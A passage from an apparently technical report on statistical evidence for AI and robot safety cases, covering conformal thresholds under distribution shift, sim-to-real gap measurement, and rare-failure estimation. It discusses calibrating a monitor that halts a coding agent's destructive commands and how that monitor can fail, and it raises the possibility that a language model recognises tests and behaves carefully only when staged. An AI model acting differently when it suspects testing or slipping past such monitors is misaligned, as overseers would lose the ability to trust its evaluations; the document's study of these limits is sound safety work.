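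The proof again uses exchangeability. If the developer also knew the new session's losses, they could choose the least cautious threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 sessions at or below α. Because the sessions are exchangeable, the new session's expected loss would then be at most α. The real rule treats the new session's loss as the largest possible, so its threshold is at least as cautious and its expected loss is no higher. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 99 misses among 999 cases at a 10% error level, which again gives the 900th smallest score as the threshold.

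But an average can conceal disasters. An expected loss of 1% is compatible with losing everything in one session out of a hundred.

### Weighting for a known shift

When only the mix of inputs changes and the developer knows the density ratio, Tibshirani and colleagues can restore the guarantee. Their method weights each calibration score in proportion to the density ratio of its case. It also weights the new case, whose unknown score it treats as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score at which the running total of weight reaches 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same weighting for label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not.

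Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections). In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and aimed for 90% coverage on the rest. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2%. When they resampled the test data to favour some conditions over others, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting brought it back to 90.8%, using the exact ratios, which they knew because they had created the shift. Coverage still varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

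The new case's own weight can also make the threshold infinite. Suppose migrations are 0.1% of destructive commands in the calibration data but 5% in deployment, a density ratio of about 50. If only one of the 999 calibration cases is a migration, a new migration carries 4.8% of the total weight. The threshold is then finite at a 10% error level but infinite at a 1% level, where the alarm has to halt every migration. Halting them all is sensible when the calibration data contain only one example.

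The weighted guarantee, like the unweighted one, averages over calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives a guarantee for the one set the developer has. In the main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the deployment data, with a density ratio of about 21. Bounds based on the largest ratio in effect reduce the size of the calibration set by a factor of 21. Pournaderi shows that the guarantee depends mostly on the average ratio over a fraction of the deployment data equal to the error level, chosen where the ratio is highest. At a 5% error level, this average is only 5.2, because four fifths of that fraction lies outside the subgroup.

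The saving disappears when α is 1% or less, because the whole of the worst part can then lie inside the subgroup, and the average is 21 again. Pournaderi also proves that every rule for choosing a threshold loses some precision, and that the loss grows with the chi-square divergence. The same divergence reduces the effective sample size when a developer reweights test results.

### Allowing for an unknown shift

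Without the density ratio, a developer can still limit the damage if the shift is small. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is V, coverage falls by at most V, since V limits the change in the probability of any event. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that also covers cases that depend on one another:

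loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The developer fixes the weights wᵢ in advance, each between 0 and 1. If conditions change slowly, older cases differ more from the new one, so they should get lower weights.

Barber and colleagues used this approach on records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted version's stayed near 90%. Unlike the density-ratio method, theirs keeps its full guarantee if there turns out to be no shift and the weights were unnecessary.

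Giving older cases less weight reduces the effective amount of calibration data. If the new case has a weight of 1 and each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the calibration weights never add up to more than 99, however long the record is. The new case then carries at least 1% of the total weight, so any error level below 1% gives an infinite threshold.

The bound also holds if the distances compare only the scores instead of the whole cases. This helps with text, where whole requests rarely match. A change in wording that does not change the monitor's scores does not reduce coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two score distributions in the share of scores below any one value. In one of its examples, the total variation bound could not guarantee 90%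 coverage at any error level, even with unlimited data, while the new bound could.

A developer can also raise the threshold in advance to cover a set of possible shifts. To keep 90% coverage for every shift with a V of at most 0.05, the developer can calibrate for 95% by using the 950th smallest of the 999 scores. Lindemann and colleagues describe similar corrections for other distances and warn that a large shift can make the threshold infinite. A small shift can do the same if the target is strict. For example, no finite threshold can guarantee 99% coverage for every shift with a V of at most 0.05. The bound T + V on a failure rate is limited in the same way, because it can't be lower than V.

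### Adjusting the threshold after deployment

The methods so far need some knowledge of the shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one that needs none but learns from its mistakes in deployment. Lindemann and colleagues give the rule. The working error level αₜ starts at the target α, and after each case it becomes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the case fell outside the threshold and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With an α of 10% and a γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working error level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next threshold more cautious. Each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

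Adding up the updates over T cases shows why this works:

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

The working error level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the threshold is infinite and misses stop, while above 1 every case counts as a miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero regardless of the data. After 10,000 cases in this example, the average miss rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%.

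Online adjustment guarantees only a long-run average miss rate. Most of the misses could fall in one month if the other months have few enough. Each update also requires finding out whether the threshold held in that case. For the alarm, someone must notice each destructive command that got through, and a customer may not miss a deleted backup for a year. Feedback is also scarce, since an agent that runs 25 destructive commands a week would take more than seven years to produce 10,000 updates. Online adjustment suits errors that are common, do little harm and are quickly visible, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task will take.

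### How far coverage falls in practice

The same shift can sharply reduce coverage in one task and barely change it in another. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained classifiers on records from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later records. Averaged over 50 training runs per task, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the least affected task and by 77.1 in the most affected. Three tasks lost more than 70 points.

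Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the measured shift had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (at most 0.19). A better predictor was how heavily the classifier relied on its most important input, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss. This result may not carry over to language models, because it held for one family of decision-tree models, while the correlation for simple neural networks was 0.43. Lee also tried online adjustment, which restored average coverage under severe shift but made the prediction sets much less informative.

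Some researchers try to correct the threshold with unlabelled deployment data, which developers can often collect easily. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) altered images and added noise, then aimed for 80% coverage. On handwritten digits with the heaviest noise, the original threshold gave only 23.9% coverage. Calibrating on the new images, with the classifier's predictions in place of true labels, raised that to 33.4%. This method's coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, so it could not have done much better. Replacing the least certain predictions with random labels raised coverage to 52.5%.

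For moderately noisy photographs of ten kinds of object, the last method overshot, raising coverage from 51.5% to 90.9% with an average of 3.8 candidate labels per image. A threshold calibrated on correctly labelled noisy images reached 80% coverage with an average of 2.3.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows how to estimate the loss of coverage without labels. A classifier can compute a score for every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. The method uses these limits to bound the coverage gap, averaged over all error levels, and chooses calibration weights that make the bound small. Correia and Louizos tested it on corrupted photographs and on wildlife images from camera traps. The bound may be loose because the limits can be far apart. A safety case also needs the gap at one error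 level more than an average over all of them.

Another option is to train the predictor so that its scores change less between calibration and deployment. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, measure this change by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance the calibration scores would have to move to match the deployment scores. They prove that the coverage gap is at most √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. If the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points when W is 0.005.

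Their method divides W into a part due to changed inputs, which it corrects by weighting, and a part due to changed relations between inputs and outcomes, which it reduces during training. On six datasets, including traffic and epidemic forecasts, it cut the coverage gap to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. The deployment data in these tests were always an unknown mixture of settings that the model had trained on, so the tests did not cover a customer whose work resembles none of the developer's training data. A gap of about 3 points may be acceptable when the error level is 10%, but it is 30 times the total allowed error when the level is 0.1%.

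Results for language models are scarcer. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, used conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a model should generate for each question during training. They trained and calibrated a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the aim that the correct answer's score would fall within the threshold 88% of the time (88% coverage). They then tested the same threshold on increasingly different questions and compared the coverage with the floor implied by the total variation penalty.

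| Test questions | Estimated distance, V | Theoretical floor | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (no shift) | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Actual coverage stayed above the floor every time, by nearly 12 percentage points under the largest shift. That fits the theory, which assumes the worst possible shift of a given size. But Fayyazi and colleagues estimated V from a few features, such as the share of questions the model could solve and the overlap in vocabulary. These features can miss differences between the calibration and test data, so the true distance may be larger and the true floor lower. Although coverage stayed above the floor, the miss rate on the science questions was 29.6%, about two and a half times the 12% the threshold was meant to allow.

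### What a calibrated threshold adds to a safety case

With the alarm, the developer can multiply two moderate rates, how often the agent tries a destructive command and how often the alarm misses one, instead of having to prove a single very low rate. If the agent tries a destructive command in 5 of every 10,000 tasks, customers who give it 50,000 tasks a week will face an average of 25 such commands a week. An alarm that catches 90% of them leaves an average of 2.5. The same method can set a threshold for stopping a session when the expected loss is too high, or for handing a task to a person when the agent is unsure.

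The obvious defeater is that the 999 destructive commands may not be exchangeable with the ones the agent will run in deployment. The agent ran none in 10,000 tests, so the developer had to get them elsewhere, perhaps by asking engineers to write them or by provoking a weaker model. A staged command to wipe a disk is probably easier to spot than a cleanup script that happens to delete a customer's only backup. If the staged commands are easier to spot, the threshold will be too low and the alarm will miss more than 10% of the destructive commands in deployment. The robot warning system failed in the same way when it missed more unsafe runs from starting positions absent from its data. A developer could reduce this risk by adding every real incident and near miss to the calibration set, although there will be few at first.

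False alarms limit how cautiously the developer can set the threshold. Suppose the agent runs 20 commands per task and the alarm halts 2% of the harmless ones. People would then have to check about 20,000 commands a week to find 22 or 23 destructive ones, and may start approving commands without looking. The developer can calibrate a second threshold on harmless commands to limit false alarms. If no single threshold can catch enough destructive commands while keeping false alarms within that limit, the monitor isn't good enough for the job.

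An agent that defers unless only one candidate answer is left can still have a high error rate on the tasks it does alone. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that the threshold leaves a single answer that is wrong on at most a share α of all questions. They note that this doesn't bound the error rate among the questions where only one answer is left. If an agent acts alone on a fifth of its tasks and α is 10%, up to half of the tasks it does alone could go wrong.

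### The number of cases that rare harms require

A finite threshold exists only if k is no larger than n. Lindemann and colleagues express this as a minimum size for the calibration set:

n ≥ (1 − α)/α

A 10% error level requires at least 9 calibration cases, a 1% level at least 99, and a level of 1 in 100,000 at least 99,999. With exactly 99,999 cases, the threshold is the highest score among them.

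Suppose the developer skips the alarm and scores ordinary tasks by how much data the agent wrongly destroys. After 99,999 tasks, conformal prediction guarantees a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 that the agent will do more damage on the next task than on any of them. This probability is an average over all the sets of tasks the developer might have drawn. To have 95% confidence in the same limit based on one particular set, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks with no damage at all, according to the rule of three. If the agent did serious damage on some of the 99,999 tasks, the guarantee only limits the probability of something worse.

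Any shift raises these numbers. If the density ratio can be as high as 10 and the developer knows nothing else about the shift, a simple method that Pournaderi describes divides the error level by 10, which raises the minimum to 999,999 cases. If the developer knows only that the total variation distance is at most V, no number of cases gives a finite threshold once V reaches 1 in 100,000. An alarm that misses only 1 destructive command in 100,000 must be calibrated on destructive commands. Even without a shift, the developer would need 99,999 of them, but the agent ran none in 10,000 tests.

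## Measuring the gap between simulators and real robots and vehicles

The methods so far deal mostly with changes in which situations occur. The gap also arises because the same situation can end differently in tests and in deployment, which is the difference between f(x) and g(x) in the earlier notation. Roboticists can measure this difference directly by running the same task or command in a simulator and on the real machine, then comparing the results. These paired runs require a situation that someone can set up twice, which is easier for a robot arm with a mug on a table than for most systems.

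The recorded difference between a real run and a simulated one may be a distance, such as how far apart the two robots end up after the same command. It may also be a difference in scores, or whether one run succeeded and the other failed.

A simulated run and a real run can disagree by chance even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose a robot succeeds on 70% of attempts from a certain starting position, and the simulator reproduces that rate perfectly. Two independent runs, one simulated and one real, will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To tell whether the simulator is too optimistic, evaluators need to compare how often only the simulated run succeeds with how often only the real run succeeds. Frequent disagreement makes that difference harder to estimate.

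### The largest gap in a random sample

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, bound the gap with very little machinery:

1. Pick a starting state and a command at random.
2. Give both to the robot and to the simulator, and measure the distance between the states they reach.
3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance.

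After N pairs, we can say with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N that at most a fraction ε of new pairs drawn in the same way will have a gap larger than any seen so far. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a larger gap counted as a failure. For an ε of 5%, 59 pairs are enough for 95% confidence. The bound limits how often a larger gap occurs but not how large that gap can be.

Akella and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot and on the small wheeled robots of Georgia Tech's Robotarium. Their simulator modeled both as a unicycle, a point with a position and a heading that moves forward and turns. For the Robotarium, they used 600 pairs, and the largest gap was 0.198 in a measure that combines position and heading. The formula gives 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of gaps are smaller, which held in a larger set of 2,400 observations. For the four-legged robot, they used 100 pairs,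 which gives 97% at the same confidence, and did not collect a larger set to check it.

### Testing a controller against the simulator plus the gap

Engineers can then use the measured gap to make simulated tests harder. At every step, Akella and colleagues added a random disturbance no larger than the gap to the simulated robot's state. They ran the controller, the program that steers the robot, through random layouts of obstacles and goals, and scored each run by whether the robot avoided a crash and how far it had to travel. By the same sampling formula as before, if a controller avoids crashing in all of 300 random scenarios, it will avoid crashing in at least 99% of such scenarios, with 95% confidence.

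They tried at least ten sets of controllers before choosing the final ones. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, point out that choosing among candidates this way requires a correction. If ten controllers are all slightly too dangerous and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Testing each on about 530 scenarios instead of 300 brings that chance below 5%. In this case the final controllers also did well in 20,000 further simulated scenarios, so luck is not a serious worry.

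All 40 hardware runs on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot succeeded. Alone, these runs show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively. Any further confidence has to come from the simulator, and that part of the argument has a weak step.

The gap bound covers a single step, but a run can last 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, independently of the others, about 63% of 200-step runs will contain at least one step that exceeds it. At the four-legged robot's 3%, nearly all runs will. One such step needn't cause a crash, but the 99% figure is based on the assumption that none occur. The simulated disturbances also point in a new random direction at each step, while a real robot with a worn wheel may drift left every time. Small errors in the same direction can add up and drive a robot into a wall, which random errors of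 the same size would rarely do.

### Gaps that vary with the state

A single bound on the gap between simulator and robot has to hold even in the state where the simulator is least accurate. If the simulator is accurate on straight paths but poor in tight turns, the controller must be equally cautious in both. A simulation-gap function avoids this by giving a separate bound for each state and command.

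Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a distance r of one of them. For each command at each sample state, they compare the next state from a simple mathematical model with the average next state from 1,000 simulator runs. They then fit the lowest function that lies above all the measured gaps, with a margin for sampling error. Finally, they add L × r to cover the states between samples, where L limits how quickly the quantities involved can change as the state changes.

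The guarantee depends on that limit, known as a Lipschitz constant (L). Such a limit is a reasonable assumption for a wheeled robot on a flat floor but a poor one for a gripper, since moving the gripper by a millimetre can decide whether it catches the rim of a cup or misses. The researchers estimate L from data, so both the measurements and the estimate could miss a sudden jump between two sample states. Finer sampling helps, but with three state variables, halving r takes about eight times as many sample states.

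In the main example, a controller had to steer a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) to a target without hitting obstacles. With an earlier gap function that ignored randomness in the simulator, the robot crashed in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position. With the new gap function, it crashed in none. The formal guarantee is weaker than that result suggests, because it gives about 96% confidence that the average path is safe, and individual paths can still hit obstacles when the average path doesn't.

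The bound was also loose. It allowed a position error of about 0.11 at each step of a hundredth of a second, although the robot can travel only 0.01 in that time at full speed. The bound varied by less than 2% across commands and hardly at all across positions, so a single number would have worked almost as well.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) fits the simulation gap function with a neural network, again under a smoothness assumption. In the paper, the robot hit an obstacle when its controller didn't account for the gap, but reached its target when the controller did.

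Neither paper tests on hardware. Both use a more detailed simulator, Gazebo or PyBullet, as the "real" side of each pair. A safety case could use these functions for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, but it would still need evidence for the gap between that simulator and the robot.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

The methods above try to bound the gap everywhere. A developer who only needs an average success rate can instead estimate the simulator's average error and subtract it. Simulated runs alone can't do this, however many there are, because the basic bounds of Vincent and colleagues require a simulator that represents reality exactly. Real runs alone are usually too few. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a policy (the program that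 chooses the robot's actions) on fewer than 50 real runs.

Prediction-powered inference uses both:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average over the pairs of (real result − simulated result)

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the pairs and the extra simulated runs are drawn at random from the same mix of tasks. That mix should be the one found in deployment.

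Suppose a developer has 50 pairs and 2,000 simulated runs, and the simulator succeeds in 72% of the simulated runs. The simulator and robot disagree in five of the pairs. Only the simulator succeeds in three of these, and only the robot succeeds in the other two. The correction is (2 − 3)/50, or −2 percentage points, so the robot's estimated success rate is 70%.

The difference within a pair is 1 or −1 in a tenth of the pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.10. That gives:

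variance from 50 real runs alone = 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.0042

variance of the combined estimate = 0.10/50 + 0.72 × 0.28/2,000 ≈ 0.0021

Halving the variance makes the 50 pairs about as informative as 100 real runs and cuts the 95% margin of error from about 13 percentage points to 9. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the pairs, so even unlimited simulated runs would make them only as informative as about 105 real runs.

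The benefit depends on how common failures are. In the table, the failure rate varies while the disagreement stays at 10%, split evenly between the two directions. The last column is for a refinement that multiplies the simulator's results by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. When the simulator is uninformative, the weight is near zero, so the simulator's results have little effect.

| Failure rate | Real runs that 50 pairs are worth, plain method | With the best weight |
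|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 115 |
| 20% | 77 | 93 |
| 10% | 44 | 62 |
| 5% | 23 | 50 |

When the failure rate is below about 12%, the plain method does worse than not using the simulator at all, because disagreements between simulated and real results add more noise than the simulated runs remove.

Fifty pairs are too few for the failure rates that matter in the coding agent's safety case. If failures occur in 3 of 10,000 runs, 50 pairs will almost certainly contain none, and the correction will be zero whether or not the simulator misses failures. Fifty pairs without a disagreement are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 5.8%, and adding that to the simulator's failure rate gives a bound with the same defect as T + V. Lowering that upper limit below 3 in 10,000 would take about 10,000 pairs without a disagreement. The developer would then have run 10,000 real tests and would have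 little need for the simulator.

### What the method has saved on hardware

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulated objects, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used over 25% fewer hardware trials than hardware testing alone would have needed for the same precision.

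They also tested π0, a general-purpose robot model, after fine-tuning it on seven objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, and the saving was a little over 20%. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The robot did well in almost all the remaining cases, and the simulator couldn't predict the few exceptions. Safety cases are usually about systems that, like this one, do well in almost every case.

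These savings are smaller than the doubling in the worked example, partly because Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals that are valid for any sample size, while the example compares only variances. To make the pairs agree, they also used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs and averaged many simulated runs around each real starting position. Their assumption that the extra simulated objects represent the same mix as the real ones is open to doubt, because the extra objects came from a public library instead of the pool that supplied the real ones.

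In driving, the gains can be much larger. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the weighted version with an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded road scenes. For estimating the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs and 781 simulated scenes were as informative as 807 real scenes. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995. The same method barely helped with a walking robot whose simulated and real tracking errors had a correlation of 0.07. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance fell by only about 6%.

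The driving result is an average distance, which every scene helps to estimate. Collisions are much rarer, and a simulator that reproduces ordinary distances to within centimetres may still simulate the moments before a crash inaccurately. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a method for averages may not capture safety-critical behaviour.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) argue in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that scarce real data still limits all such methods. Their alternative uses many simulators, most of them wrong, to bet on whether the next real result will be above or below the current estimate. Real results that follow a confident bet count for more in the average. They tested this on 119 real trials in which a robot arm moved a bucket to a target. Most sets of simulators improved on a plain average of the same trials, but a deliberately skewed set did not. The practical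 version has no guarantee of accuracy yet, so it is better suited to planning tests than to supporting a bound in a safety case.

### Ranking policies correctly

Many developers use simulators to choose between policies, which only requires ranking them correctly. Simulators have become very good at this. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a learned simulator, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took a given action. The simulator's scores for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with their scores on a leaderboard of real-robot tests. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for 18 policies, each with 20 real and 50 simulated runs.

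*Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks instead of policies. It matched each simulated scene to a real one for 22 combinations of robot and task, from sorting objects to handling towels. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated score was at most 0.11 too low or 0.08 too high. For 14 of the combinations, tuning the simulator to recorded robot motions reduced the average error from 0.055 to 0.044, though it increased the error on one task.

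A high correlation between simulated and real failure rates doesn't make the simulated rates accurate. If a simulator misses exactly half of every policy's failures, its failure rates correlate perfectly with the real ones but are half as high. Correlation also depends on which policies are compared. A simulator can easily separate very good policies from very bad ones, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation becomes unstable when the real success rates are close together. The paper therefore also reports a measure that penalises ranking two policies in the wrong order more heavily when the real difference between them is larger.

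Learned simulators tend to overestimate how often a robot succeeds, which is the more dangerous direction of error. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates predicted by its own learned simulator and by baseline ones with known outcomes from a physics simulator. The line fitted to the baseline predictions was 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the success rate in the physics simulator, so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. The baselines often showed the task being completed after the gripper had missed the object. The paper's own simulator removed most of this bias, but the comparison did not involve a real robot.

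Single runs are harder to predict than averages. The best simulator in *WorldLine* (2026) predicted 74% of individual outcomes correctly, with a vision-language model judging its videos. If the other 26% were evenly split between false successes and false failures, the 50 pairs in the worked example would be equivalent to only about 40 real runs under the plain method.

These comparisons often include few real runs. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated ranking against hardware on one task with three policies. Two policies succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robot arms and found similar patterns of success in simulation and reality, with three trials per task in each. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. *PolaRiS* (2025) used 20 real runs per policy in each of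 six environments. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a larger effort that used over 1,600 real runs to check a simulator based on the video model Veo, but this is still only about 40 runs for each combination of policy and task.

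### What driving rules ask of a simulator

Carmakers would have to drive an enormous distance to show through road tests alone that crashes are rare, so they have a practical reason to rely on simulation. Regulators accept simulated evidence only if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible.

UNECE, the UN commission that develops international vehicle regulations, explains how to assess a simulator's credibility in its guidelines on validating automated driving. The guidelines combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. The EU's 2022 regulation on type approval (the approval a model needs before sale) for fully automated vehicles contains a similar assessment. It covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are properly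 trained, and whether it suits its intended purpose.

Three parts of the assessment bear directly on a transfer argument. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests, in practice through paired runs on a track or replays of recorded drives. It has to state the simulator's scope and limits, so that agreement on dry motorways doesn't count as evidence about snow. It also has to carry out a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find which ones most affect the result. If stopping distance depends heavily on tyre friction and hardly at all on the colour of the sky, the friction model needs better evidence than the sky model.

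The robotics benchmark in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) is one example of a sensitivity analysis. It shifts the camera or changes the lighting at three levels of severity, and reports results for each kind of change separately because a combined score would hide which one causes the failures.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. Where the case relies on simulation, the developer has to argue that the simulator is good enough for the claim it supports. None of these documents sets one accuracy figure for every simulator. The manufacturer proposes and justifies a threshold, and the approval authority or assessor judges whether it is strict enough. This flexibility is sensible because an error of half a metre matters much more in a parking manoeuvre than in a test of route planning. But because thresholds vary,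 a reader learns little from the word "validated" without knowing the threshold and the range of conditions.

### Pairing runs of a language model

The statistical methods for paired runs, including the sampling formula and prediction-powered inference, apply unchanged to language models because they need only random cases and a result for each. The coding agent's developer could give it the same tasks in the sandbox and in a full copy of a customer's system, and count how often only one of the two runs ends in a destructive command. Borrowing from the driving rules, the developer could also state which tools and kinds of task the sandbox has been checked against real use for, and vary the sandbox's delays and permissions to see which of them change the agent's behaviour.

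The smoothness assumption doesn't hold for computer commands. Robot states a centimetre apart usually lead to similar results, but commands that differ by one character can delete different folders. Commands have no natural measure of distance to which a limit like L could apply, so a gap measured on one task gives little evidence of the gap on a similar-looking task.

Repeating a situation is also harder. An experimenter can put the mug back on the table, but a customer's system changes once the agent has worked on it, and so do the outside services it connects to. The developer can restore a saved copy, but would then be comparing the sandbox with a much better simulation, not with the real system. On the live system, the agent's failures would cause real damage. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can differ even in identical surroundings.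 The developer needs several runs in each setting to separate that randomness from the effect of the sandbox.

The physics of a robot arm is the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A conventional controller may respond to unrealistic lighting or friction in a simulator, but a paired run on hardware will reveal that. A capable language model, however, may recognise either run in a pair as a test. If it behaves carefully in both the sandbox and the copied system because both look staged, the measured gap will be zero, however the agent behaves with customers. This problem can now affect robots too, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can control them.

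## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Software that flies an airliner may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate such a rate. By the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence requires about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer or 340 years for a thousand running side by side. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because it assumes that the programs fail independently. Confirming independence would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate.

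Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year with Bayesian statistics. Suppose that before any testing, every failure rate λ seems equally plausible. After t hours with no failure, λ has the probability density t e^(−λt), and the chance of getting through another t hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running another year without failing. Similarly, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the coding agent has an even chance of completing its next 10,000 tasks without one, and customers submit that many in a day and a half.

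### What driving fleets have shown

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same calculation for self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

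Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance at average crash rates.

| Outcome of crash | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
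| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

If the human rate is accurate, three serious crashes are few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is more than 85% below it. The evidence is this strong because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. But the comparison combines serious injuries and deaths, so it doesn't establish the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock asked about.

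A record with no serious crashes can be weak evidence if it covers too few miles. The fleet had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both cities. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper confidence bound at 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, which puts the bound at 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

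The comparison also depends on how Waymo calculates human crash rates. Waymo leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police, although that national estimate may not fit every city. None of these adjustments can account for places where the cars don't drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

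So far, the fleet's early record has predicted its later one well. At 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and at 271.3 million miles the figure is 93%. But a long record covers many software versions, and miles driven by an old version support a claim about the current one only if the updates introduced no new dangers.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

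Littlewood and Strigini's even chance assumes that the developer knows nothing before testing. Developers usually have some evidence, such as a design review or the record of an earlier version. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues later developed, combines this evidence with failure-free operation.

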